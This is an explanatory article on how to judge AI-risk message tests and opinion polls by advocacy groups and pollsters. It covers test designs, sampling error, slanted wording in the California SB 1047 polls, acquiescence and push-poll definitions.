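# How far to trust AI risk message tests run by advocacy groups and pollsters

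## What an AI risk message test is and what it can show

A message test is a study that shows people arguments or slogans to find out which ones appeal to them or change their views. An AI risk message test does this with arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence, such as that AI will take jobs, harm children, help terrorists build weapons or escape human control. Researchers also test opposing arguments in the same way, such as that AI will make a country richer or that strict rules will let China pull ahead.

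The sponsor of a test, meaning the organisation that pays for it or runs it, usually has a stake in the result. AI safety groups want to know which warnings win support for regulation, while industry bodies want to know which arguments win support for lighter or more uniform rules. TechNet, for instance, is an association of technology executives that favours one national AI policy over separate state laws, and 76% of the voters in its *New Poll* preferred one national policy. Some researchers work for a political party's cause. The slides in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) rank topics for online videos by how much they raise support for Democrats. Commercial pollsters and communications consultancies run tests for clients or to advertise their own skill.

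Campaigns use the results quickly. Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* that in late October 2026 the Democratic group Tomorrow Together commissioned surveys in four competitive congressional districts. The group then launched a $4 million advertising campaign against the districts' Republican incumbents, who had voted for a budget bill that would have blocked state AI regulation.

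### Five designs

The simplest design is a policy poll with arguments inside the question. The pollster describes a proposal, gives a sentence or two from each side, and asks whether respondents support it. In one item of *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, respondents read what supporters and critics say about government safety tests on AI models. Afterward, 59% supported the tests and 23% opposed them. In a harder version by a commercial pollster, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when the question mentioned the possibility of losing the lead to China. Such a poll can show how people divide on one wording after reading those particular arguments, but not whether the arguments changed anyone's view, because every respondent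 read the same ones and nobody answered without them.

In a rating or ranking test, respondents judge the messages themselves. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, Toscano and Stone (2026) took quotations from five public figures, removed the names and asked voters whether they agreed. Pope Leo XIV came top with 60% and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came last with 32%. Part of the gap is probably due to the Pope's statement being milder. It urged people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment", which few people would oppose, while Andreessen's called AI possibly the best thing civilisation has ever made.

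Ranking tests make people choose between messages. In a common method called MaxDiff, people repeatedly pick the best and worst message from small sets. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used it in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to rank 18 AI warnings for the Seismic Foundation, a group that works on public engagement with AI risk. Job losses ranked near the top and extinction at the bottom. Ranking is good at separating messages that would get similar scores on a five-point scale, but one message will always come first, even if none of them would change anyone's mind.

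A pre-post design asks the same people the same question before and after a message. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk where Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Much of that increase comes from the answer format, because respondents chose between seven ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer twice.

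So answers in that room did change, but the design can't show how much of the change came from the arguments, because the same people also sat among a sympathetic crowd and answered a question whose purpose was fairly plain. Kestin and Soares themselves mention social pressure. People also give different answers when they are asked the same question twice. In the main round of AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll by a research group that studies the future of AI, 20% of respondents raised their estimate of catastrophe after reading one short argument and 15% lowered it. Counting only the increases would have suggested a good deal of persuasion, even though they were mostly offset by decreases.

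Focus groups with dials are much smaller. Participants turn a dial up or down as they like or dislike what they hear in a script, and a moderator then asks them why. Their answers can explain a reaction in a way that percentages alone can't. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that "AI is making people dumber" got a weak response because users didn't think it was making *them* dumber. But a few small groups can't show what share of the country would react the same way, or whether any change in participants' views lasts after the session.

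The fifth design is a randomised experiment with a control group, and it needs a longer explanation.

### Random assignment, control groups and luck

Random assignment means that a lottery, usually run by the survey software, decides which message each respondent sees. Some respondents draw no message, or an irrelevant one, and they form the control group. The lottery takes no account of age, party or feelings about AI, so the groups start out alike on average, including in ways that nobody thought to measure. If their answers differ afterwards by more than luck would explain, the message made the difference. The persuasion effect is the size of that difference:

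persuasion effect = average later answer of people who saw the message − average later answer of the control group

This is also the measure that academic researchers use, for instance in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025).

The clearest commercial example is *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) by Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communications. It tested arguments in favour of AI, but the design would work just as well for warnings. The polling firm FocalData surveyed 2,004 British adults. Of these, 325 saw no argument and just said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK; 45% did. The others each read one of five arguments, about 150 words long, before answering the same question.

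| Argument | Support for AI | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% | +11 points |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% | +7 points |
| AI will make Britain a global success story | 48% | +3 points |
| AI can make us all better off | 46% | +1 point |
| AI can be developed safely and responsibly | 45% | 0 |

Teneo reported that only the public services argument had a statistically significant effect. Whether an effect is significant depends on sampling error, the chance variation in who ends up in a group. For a percentage *p* among *n* people, the usual margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 5 points either way for 45% of 325 people. A comparison of two groups includes the sampling error of both, so the margin for the difference is nearly 8 points. (Weighting the sample to match the population would typically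 widen it a little more.) The 11-point gap exceeds that margin, and the 7-point gap falls just short of it.

By the same arithmetic, the true effect of the public services argument could plausibly be from about 3 to 19 points, and its 4-point lead over the everyday life argument could easily be due to chance. Teneo's headline that "only one argument really changed minds" therefore overstates the result. One argument passed the threshold and another came close, but the experiment was too small to show which was more effective. Testing five arguments at once also makes it more likely that at least one will pass the threshold by chance, although an 11-point gap is large enough to remain statistically significant after the standard correction for this.

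Random assignment is easy to confuse with random sampling. Random sampling selects participants in a way meant to make them resemble the public, while random assignment sorts people who are already taking part into groups. If the participants don't resemble the public, an experiment can still measure a real effect on them, but the result may be a poor guide to everyone else.

What a test can show also depends on what it compares. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly gave 815 people different packets of articles to read. Some packets described AI in human terms ("how they think"), and others contained the same articles with that language edited out. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views of AI. Another group read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially. Comparing the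 edited and unedited packets isolates the effect of the wording, but it can't show the effect of reading about AI at all, because everyone in that comparison read about AI.

### Bias and noise

Sampling error is a form of noise that scatters results in both directions. It shrinks as the sample grows, but halving it takes four times as many people. Bias pushes results in one direction, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it, so a survey that asks a million people a slanted question will give a precise but wrong answer.

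A 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, illustrates the difference. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and several surveys have since used its exact wording. In Kestin and Soares's comparison, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it, as did 70% of 1,001 US voters and 93% of the audience at the Harvard talk, surveyed before Soares spoke. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* puts agreement among the general population at 59%.

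The three samples that Kestin and Soares compare have sampling errors of about six points or less, so chance can't explain a spread from 40% to 93%. The samples differed in people, dates and settings. Each figure may be accurate for the group it describes. Bias arises when someone presents the audience of a talk about extinction as representative of the public, and a larger audience wouldn't have removed that bias.

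### Four claims a sponsor may make

Sponsors draw four kinds of conclusion from message tests, and each one needs stronger evidence than the one before:

1. This share of the public holds this view.
2. People like this message best.
3. This message changes minds.
4. This message will work in a campaign.

A claim about what share of the public holds a view needs a fair question and a sample that resembles the public, but it doesn't need a control group. In the surveys for Tomorrow Together, Democrats led by seven to ten points, depending on the district, on which party voters trust to hold AI executives accountable. If the questions and samples were sound, that is a valid finding about opinion in those four districts.

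To say that people like a message best, a sponsor also needs to compare it fairly with other messages. One of Teneo's headlines, that the public now focuses on safety rather than jobs, rests on such a comparison. Respondents picked the most important drawback of AI from a list of six, and 24% chose unpredictable harms, 22% fraud and abuse, and 15% the loss of middle-income jobs. Teneo tested the arguments for AI in a randomised experiment, which gives decent evidence that talk of better public services raises support for AI. It tested the arguments against AI only through this pick-one question, so it has no evidence about whether safety warnings lower support.

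Showing that a message changes minds requires random assignment and a control group, or something close to them. High ratings from readers are a poor substitute. Teneo's respondents rated the argument about safe and responsible development highly for credibility and relevance, but their support for AI was exactly the same as the control group's. Which opinion the researchers measure afterwards also matters. Blue Rose Research pooled experiments on more than 1,000 videos and concluded that populist messages about AI raise support for Democrats more than messages on other topics do. That finding is useful to a Democratic campaign, but it doesn't show that the videos changed what viewers think about AI.

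Predicting whether a message will succeed in a campaign is harder still. People in a survey experiment are shown the message and answer minutes later, before any opponent has replied, whereas voters at home can skip the advertisement, hear the rebuttal or forget the message by election day. Toscano and Stone came closer to campaign conditions with a randomised experiment on candidates. Each respondent considered a Democrat or a Republican with one stance on AI and said whether that stance would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Random assignment makes the comparison between stances fair, but the outcome is still people's forecast of their own behaviour, and Toscano and Stone advise taking such reports "with a grain of salt".

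The best evidence would come from running advertisements in randomly chosen areas and comparing the votes there with those in areas left without them. Curi describes the Tomorrow Together campaign as a key test of whether anxiety about AI sways elections. But the group picked its districts because they were competitive, so we can't use their results alone to separate the effect of the advertisements from other influences on voters that autumn.

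### Four links that can break

The conclusion of a message test depends on the question, the comparison, the sample and the reporting, and any of these can fail on its own. The question may push people towards an answer or measure the wrong thing. The test may have no comparison. The sample may differ from the public, or include people who click through without reading. The sponsor may publish or headline only the results that suit it.

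Random assignment protects the comparison but doesn't fix a test's other weaknesses. A sponsor could randomize properly but survey careless respondents and publish only the message that won. Teneo published the results for all five arguments, including the four that missed the threshold, so readers can check its headline against the numbers.

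## How question wording changes the answer

In 2024, supporters and opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 repeatedly polled voters about it, and their results were so far apart that the wording must explain most of the gap. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required developers to write safety plans and test for catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of good practice if its model then caused serious harm. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

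On the supporters' side, the AI Policy Institute ran three polls that summer. The July poll found 59% in support and 20% opposed. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group, has a copy of the full questions and overall percentages on its website, titled *SB 1047 Survey*. The AI Policy Institute's early August *Poll* found 65% in support and 25% opposed. The late August poll found 70% in support, according to The American Prospect, a US magazine.

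The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, also commissioned a poll that August. It found that 28% of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). Support for the bill almost certainly didn't change from 65% to 28% to 70% in one month.

In September the institute polled again, with wording it had agreed with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who was then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. The three descriptions that respondents read differ in nearly every respect:

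| | Institute, July | Chamber, August | Institute and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Safety tests | Implementing "orders from state bureaucrats" | Safety protocols, audits, certified compliance |
| New regulator | None | A state agency to determine how AI models can be developed | A state board |
| Penalty | Liability for catastrophic harm after poor precautions | Fines of tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies" | Lawsuits by the attorney general |
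| Dangers | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons |
| Costs | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving, with their investment and jobs | More concentrated power, harm to open-source AI |
| $100 million threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Loaded words | "fear mongering", "needlessly" | "bureaucrats", "burdensome" | The bill's official title, which promises "Safe and Secure Innovation" |
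| Support / oppose | 59% / 20% | 28% / 46% | 62% / 25% |

Rosenblatt's respondents read about an agency, fines and departing companies, but not about the bill's purpose or safety tests. The phrase "small startup companies" was also misleading. A California Assembly committee analysis described the models in question as costing at least $100 million in computing power to train, and few people would call a company that can afford that small. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill's own language on penalties. This is a partial defence, because the bill did carry financial penalties and still included a new regulatory office when the poll took place, although legislators removed that office days later. But a description that lists only a bill's drawbacks is unfair even if each one is real. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called the survey a push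 poll, meaning persuasion disguised as a survey.

Rosenblatt's summary reports that likely voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 may hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the survey's five questions measured that concern. The concern came from the text respondents read before answering.

The institute's July question was fairer because it gave reasons on both sides, with more for opponents, but it still wasn't neutral. Supporters warned of biological weapons, while opponents complained of red tape and accused supporters of "fear mongering", which sounds more like an insult than a reason to oppose a law. The question also left out the new regulatory office. When the institute asked about that office separately, 53% supported it, 13% opposed it and 34% weren't sure. That was the lowest support for any of the eight provisions in the survey. Mentioning a regulator therefore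 probably reduces support for a bill somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the Chamber's 46% opposition.

The highest figures came from organisations that sponsored the bill. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned a poll in May that found 77% support. In September, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign. Both questions mentioned biological weapons and a power grid shutdown among the possible harms, and neither included an argument against the bill. Support was near 80% among people who read only the case for the bill, mostly between 60% and 70% among those who read both sides, and 28% among those who read only the case against.

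### A rise that may not be a trend

The institute's three summer polls appear to show growing support. Each had a margin of error of about four to five points, so the margin for a change between two polls is about seven points. The six-point rise from July to early August could be chance, but the 11-point rise over the whole summer probably isn't.

Even so, persuasion may not explain the rise in support. Between July and early August, opposition also rose by five points, and the share of people who weren't sure fell from 22% to about 10%. Support for each provision rose by a similar amount, from 74% to 83% for safety measures, from 73% to 82% for an emergency shutdown and from 70% to 80% for liability. If people had been learning about the bill, their support would probably have grown more for some provisions than for others. A uniform rise looks more like the result of a change in who answered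 or in how the survey handled undecided people, although news coverage may also have made voters more willing to pick a side. Legislators then amended the bill before the third poll in late August, so respondents were judging a different version, even though the question opened with the same sentence as in July.

The treatment of undecided people can matter a great deal. In the July survey, the institute asked the same 1,000 people about the same bill in several ways:

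| Question | For the bill | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support or oppose it? (after arguments) | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Whose arguments do you most agree with? | 57% | 16% | 27% |
| Should Newsom sign or veto it? | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Should your representatives vote for it? | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Is it too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough? | 85% | 14% | No such option |

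The 85% combines "just right" (60%) with "not aggressive enough" (25%). Without a "not sure" option, undecided people had to pick another answer, and "just right" was the easiest. Opposition stayed between 14% and 20% throughout. A sensible summary is that about half of respondents leaned towards the bill, fewer than a fifth leaned against it and about a third had no real opinion. A sponsor could have used any figure from 47% to 85% as the headline.

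### What agreed wording settles

The poll with Ball followed criticism of earlier surveys on the bill. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the answers of 1,018 likely voters, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The first question gave the opponents' case before the supporters'. Opponents said that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. In response, 62% of voters polled supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

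When respondents considered further arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. A later question named people and organisations on each side. Supporters included most of the state legislature, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk. Opponents included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed and many AI startups. On that question, the supporters' lead shrank from 26 points to 15 (48% to 33%).

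Ball had every reason to object to wording that favoured the bill, yet the poll using wording he accepted came within a few points of the institute's polls in July and early August. The institute's results therefore didn't depend on a description that only a supporter would accept. Supporters of the bill would almost certainly reject the Chamber's description.

Support in the poll fell from 62% to 48%, but the question changed along with the information. Respondents first said whether they supported a bill and later which side they agreed with, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the arguments and names. The poll therefore doesn't settle how support would hold up in a real campaign. Party loyalty probably played a part, since the list had Pelosi on one side and Musk on the other. On the question with names, 50% of Democrats sided with supporters, compared with the 68% who had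 backed the bill at first. Republican support fell only from 53% to 47%.

Two authors can also miss the same things, and neither the institute nor Ball told respondents about the $100 million threshold or what compliance would cost. Their agreement on the wording also doesn't extend to the headline, whose "2.5x" comes from the first question, the most favourable of the three. The ratio on the question with names was less than 1.5 to 1.

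### Agreeing with a statement

The AI Policy Institute's national survey of June 2026 contains most of the common problems of question design, and anyone can check them because the institute published every question. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) leads with the finding that 86% of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. It also reports that 84% agreed with a statement about losing control of AI, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Between 6% and 8% disagreed.

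All three were agree/disagree items, which are prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some people agree to be polite or to finish sooner, and others assume a survey wouldn't state something doubtful. The usual check is to give a random half of the sample the opposite statement, such as "Companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI before they can prove they can control it." If 82% agree with the original but only 65% disagree with the reverse, the 17-point gap is a sign of acquiescence. The institute used only the cautious version of each statement, so nobody can calculate that gap for its survey.

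Another question in the same survey suggests that the agreement is soft. In the AI Policy Institute toplines, respondents also considered a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. This proposal resembles the statement that 82% agreed with, yet 63% chose it when the alternative was no regulation, and only 21% did when the alternative was a set of safety rules. The ban is stricter, since it would also stop systems that are better than today's but not smarter than humans, so acquiescence isn't the only explanation for the gap. Still, a legislator who saw only the 82% would badly overestimate support for halting development.

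The item on losing control is also double-barrelled, meaning that it asks about two things but allows only one answer. Respondents had to agree or disagree with the combined statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. Someone who doubts that the risk is serious but wants Congress to look into it has no accurate answer, and neither does someone who thinks the risk is serious but would rather leave it to the states. In its chart, the institute presents the 84% result under the label "Congress should ensure the loss-of-control risk is addressed", which omits the more contestable claim that the risk is serious.

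The institute describes its questions as having "neutral ordering, balanced framing, and no advocacy-push items". That is largely true of the eight items that asked whether respondents supported or opposed a single policy, because each included a reason for and a reason against. The item on shared international standards included a strong objection, that such agreements could hold America back while China carries on without restrictions, and support was 55%, the lowest of the eight. The three agree/disagree items, one of which supplies the headline figure, are not balanced, because they include no opposing argument. They are also advocacy-push items, if that means items that present only the sponsor's side.

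### Weak alternatives in forced choices

A forced choice makes respondents pick between two stated positions. It largely avoids acquiescence, because there is no single statement to agree with, but the result depends heavily on what the other position is. The June survey shows this well, since the institute tested the same options against different opponents:

| Option | When the alternative had no AI rules | When the alternative had guardrails |
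|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI | 63% | 21% |
| Ban on new local data centres | 57% | 38% |

The data centre ban was worded identically both times, so the 19-point fall comes from the change of alternative (or from the order of the questions). The institute sensibly interprets the 63% for a ban on more powerful AI as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". But the same reasoning applies to its own preferred policy, guardrails, which beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. Part of that 78% must also be a refusal of no regulation. The guardrails option was described as stopping AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, with no mention of cost. The other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, which even industry groups rarely argue for. TechNet, for instance, asks for one national policy. A harder test would have compared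 guardrails with lighter rules and told respondents what each would cost.

The institute also draws a wrong conclusion from one of the data centre pairings. It reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre if it comes with guardrails. But both options in that question allowed the data centre, so respondents could not reject it. When a ban was available, only 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the data centre with guardrails. The guardrails were also a generous bundle that included transparency rules and retraining for workers, but nothing about electricity or water, two common reasons for objecting to a data centre.

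The survey's broadest claim is that support for federal oversight persists across eight framings, from 59% for national security testing to 78% for guardrails rather than no regulation. Oversight won all eight by at least five to two, which is decent evidence that most voters in this sample lean towards it. But the range doesn't measure the effect of wording, because the questions also proposed different policies, including testing for national security risks, a review like the one for new drugs, and government-led standards.

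The institute mentions split samples, in which random groups get different versions of a question. But the toplines show a reduced sample only for a few background questions, such as how people voted in 2024, and not for any of the eight framings. If everyone answered all eight, people who had supported oversight once or twice may have kept supporting it to stay consistent.

Sometimes two polls seem to contradict each other only because they offered different options. In TechNet's poll, 76% preferred one national policy on AI, while in the institute's survey 16% would bar states from regulating it. But another 50% of the institute's respondents would let states regulate until Congress acts, and many of them could have told TechNet, without contradicting themselves, that they prefer a national policy. TechNet can present its result as support for overriding state laws and the institute can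 present its own as opposition, even though most of the voters may hold the same view in both polls.

### What respondents read just before

Earlier questions can change later answers by bringing certain facts to mind. Just before asking about SB 1047, Rosenblatt told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. He then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry, and 80% said very or somewhat important. Right after endorsing that goal, they read about a law that might drive AI companies away. The question order probably added to opposition to the bill, but since everyone apparently got the same order, there's no way to tell how much.

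The institute's June survey has the opposite problem. If its toplines follow the order of the questionnaire, respondents answered 13 questions about AI policy before they said whether AI made them more excited or more concerned. Several of those questions mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. 56% said they were more concerned and 18% more excited. The Pew Research Center (2025) lists a similar question directly after one on how much people have heard about AI, so respondents come to it with fewer dangers in mind. Pew also varies which of the first two answers appears first, to cancel out any advantage of the top position.

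### Prompted worry and worry in daily life

A prompted question names the danger and asks people to react to it, while an unprompted one lets them answer in their own words. A question that has them choose from a list falls between the two. These formats give very different impressions of people's views on extinction.

Rethink Priorities polled US adults in April 2023 and asked them to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list. An estimated 4% picked AI, which came last among the five specific threats, behind nuclear war (42%), climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic. Shortly before, the polling firm YouGov had asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and 17% answered "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely", or 44% in total. A campaign might quote the 44% and an opponent the 4%, but the figures come from different questions. Someone can consistently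 think that extinction from AI is somewhat likely and that extinction from nuclear war is more likely.

The time horizon matters too. YouGov set no time limit. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of respondents considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely in the next 10 years, and 22% in the next 50. When it asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, 72% answered only a little or not at all. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The concern people express when a survey asks about AI may have little influence on how they vote.

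Even for a prompted question, the answer scale can account for much of the result. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of 1,509 US adults were concerned about this in summer 2025. Respondents could say they were extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned, or that the topic was unfamiliar, and the first three answers all counted as concern. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that 37% of US adults worried about AI "only a little bit" and 19% not at all. It reasonably reported that most people worry little. If it had counted everyone outside the "not at all" group as worried, as Verasight in effect did, it could have reported that about 81% of US adults worry about AI.

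### Separating wording from everything else

Wording does not explain every gap between two polls. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. A few months later, Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and got 70%. The 15-point difference must come mostly from other sources, such as the sample, the dates or the answer options.

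The same two polls differed much more on whether AI would do more good than harm. Monmouth found that 9% of people expected it to, while Rethink Priorities found 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered more gradations between good and harm, which let people with a mild preference express it. Rethink Priorities suggests both explanations but doesn't claim that either one accounts for the gap.

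Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, while YouGov had found 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities' question referred to "some" technology leaders who wanted a pause and included the view of leaders who disagreed, while one of YouGov's questions mentioned more than 1,000 signatures. The more balanced wording may explain the lower support, though one of YouGov's three versions also included a statement of opposition and still found 60%.

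A split sample isolates the effect of wording by showing different versions of a question to similar groups. In its 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities showed about 1,400 people a statement of concern about biased algorithms and privacy violations. A similar number saw a version that ranked these problems above more speculative harms. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 for the plain statement and 1.0 for the version with the ranking. The added ranking almost certainly caused this modest difference. The result also suggests that much of the public doesn't see present harms and catastrophic risks as competing concerns.

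### Did concern about losing control fall by half?

AI safety campaigners have circulated the claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, according to the Seismic Foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people. They use it as evidence that warnings about extinction don't work. The trend is only meaningful if both surveys asked the same question of similar groups of people.

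There's no good evidence that they did. Seismic carried out its survey once, in June 2025, so the 67% must come from an earlier survey, and the claim circulates without the wording of either question. Seismic's own accounts point the other way. Its announcement of Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) described concern about AI as close to breaking through to the mainstream. Four months later, Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing partly on the same survey, wrote that concern about loss-of-control scenarios was "holding steady" at around 60%. (They did describe polls on other AI harms as mixed.)

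A different question could easily produce a 31-point drop without anyone changing their mind. In the institute's June survey, support for a ban on more powerful AI differed by 42 points depending on the alternative offered. Rethink Priorities repeated the same question about worry between 2023 and 2025 and found a modest rise. It estimated that a random adult from 2025 would be more worried than one from April 2023 about 59% of the time. That question covers AI in general and only Americans, so the result can't rule out a fall in one specific fear across five countries, but it is still better evidence than two percentages from different surveys. The claim of a halving shouldn't be used until someone produces two matching questions.

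### Briefing people first

Most of these polls ask people about policies they have barely heard of, after a sentence or two from each side. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives them much more information. For its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 1,202 adults spent about 20 minutes on a survey in summer 2025. They read a briefing on what AI can do and what worries people about it, then a proposal to test AI programs before companies use them for decisions such as loans, hiring and medical coverage. After rating five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order, 79% favoured it and 20% opposed it.

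The ratings along the way show that people can find an argument convincing without taking its side, so any poll that asks whether an argument is convincing can mislead. Each supporting argument convinced between 77% and 84% of respondents, and each opposing argument convinced between 59% and 69%. In the first pair, the figures were 83% and 60%, so at least 43% found both sides convincing. This isn't all acquiescence, since people can see merit in both sides. But an opponent of testing could truthfully announce that 69% of Americans are convinced by the argument that it would give federal bureaucrats too much power, without mentioning that 79% of the same people favoured the proposal.

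The format also has weaknesses. Several supporting arguments described real cases, such as people whom a computer system had wrongly accused of benefit fraud, while the opposing ones were mostly about general principles. The final question had no "not sure" option. On an earlier scale, 70% of respondents rated the proposal above "just tolerable", so at least nine points of the 79% came from people who found it just tolerable or worse. The result also reflects what people think after 20 minutes of reading, which is longer than most voters will ever spend on an AI bill.

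## When a message test is called a push poll

Politicians and commentators often call a poll with unfair questions a "push poll", but pollsters use the term for something worse. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the leading professional body for US survey researchers, defines push polls as political telemarketing disguised as research (AAPOR, 2022). The callers want to persuade large numbers of voters rather than measure their opinions, and according to Ballotpedia's *Push polling* they don't collect and analyse the answers. Inventing results is a separate offence. In August 2026, AAPOR (2026) condemned an organisation that had admitted producing fake polls.

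AAPOR wrote its definition with telephone calls in mind, but online surveys can also disguise campaigning. In 2017 the Trump/Pence campaign circulated a web survey about the media that asked for donations at the end. AAPOR (2017) condemned this as fundraising under the guise of a survey, a practice it groups with push polling.

Negative information alone doesn't make a push poll. Campaigns test attacks before they spend money on them, and AAPOR counts this as legitimate research. The table applies its main signs to two AI polls whose critics accused them of manipulation:

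| | Push poll | Message test | Chamber of Commerce, 2024 | Blue Rose Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | Often many thousands | Usually 400 to 1,500 | 1,005 | 2,716 to 8,559 per survey |
| Length | One or a few questions | More than a few | At least five questions | At least eight in the main survey |
| Answers analysed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who is behind it | No name, or a false one | Polling firm named; client may stay hidden | Polling firm named | Polling firm named |

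The number of people contacted matters because a pollster gains little precision beyond about a thousand interviews, while someone who wants to move votes needs to talk to as many voters as possible. The Insights Association, a trade body for the research industry, cites a rule of thumb of 500 to 1,000 people for a poll and tens of thousands for advocacy calls.

AAPOR lets pollsters hide the client from respondents because knowing who paid could bias their answers. That reason doesn't apply to people who read the results. AAPOR also lists random sampling as a mark of a real survey, but most AI message tests recruit from online panels, so nearly all of them would fail that criterion.

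### The Chamber's question on SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener told The American Prospect that the California Chamber of Commerce had used a "manipulative push poll question" that described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". He was right that the question was manipulative, but the poll was a real survey. The firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters over four days, asked about more than SB 1047 and reported a margin of error. Respondents had no vote on the bill, and turning all of them against it would have changed the minds of only about one in 20,000 of California's more than 20 million registered voters.

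A slanted poll mainly misleads the people who hear about the results, whereas a push poll misleads the people who answer it. The Chamber got its poll into Politico's California newsletter just before the final floor votes, and didn't publish the full results until later that day. Anyone who saw only the percentages couldn't know that respondents had just read a list of the bill's drawbacks.

AAPOR also judges message tests by whether they include false or misleading statements and whether they treat respondents with fairness and respect. The phrase "small startup companies" is enough for the Chamber's question to fail that standard. The poll was badly slanted and broke the profession's rules for message tests, which is a serious fault, but it wasn't a push poll. In the same article, a Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill called it a "push question", which is a better term.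 The polls in which the bill's sponsors gave only their own side weren't push polls either.

### ITIF's case against Blue Rose Research

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a US think tank that favours rapid technological progress. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls Blue Rose Research's report on AI and affordability "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". This is much the same accusation as calling it a push poll, though *Polling as Propaganda* doesn't use that term.

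The report combines several web-panel surveys, the main one with 6,594 respondents on March 11, 2026. That is well above AAPOR's usual range, but online interviews are cheap and Blue Rose also uses large samples for neutral work. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), a survey of how Americans use AI done in partnership with Blue Rose, had 5,660 respondents. Blue Rose broke down many of its answers by how people had voted, which someone running a push poll would have no reason to do. So this wasn't a push poll, but several of ITIF's charges are about bias and need to be checked against the questions.

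ITIF's best charge concerns the choice between workers and profits. Blue Rose asked which should be the government's priority:

- helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limits tech companies' profits (58%)
- giving tech companies incentives to innovate so that America outcompetes other countries, even if they profit while eliminating jobs (20%)

In the question, companies bear the burden of helping workers, while people like the respondent bear the burden of innovation. A fairer question would have given helping workers a downside that ordinary people might feel, such as higher taxes or slower growth. But ITIF also weakened the pro-industry option by quoting it with an ellipsis in place of the best reason to choose it, outcompeting the rest of the world.

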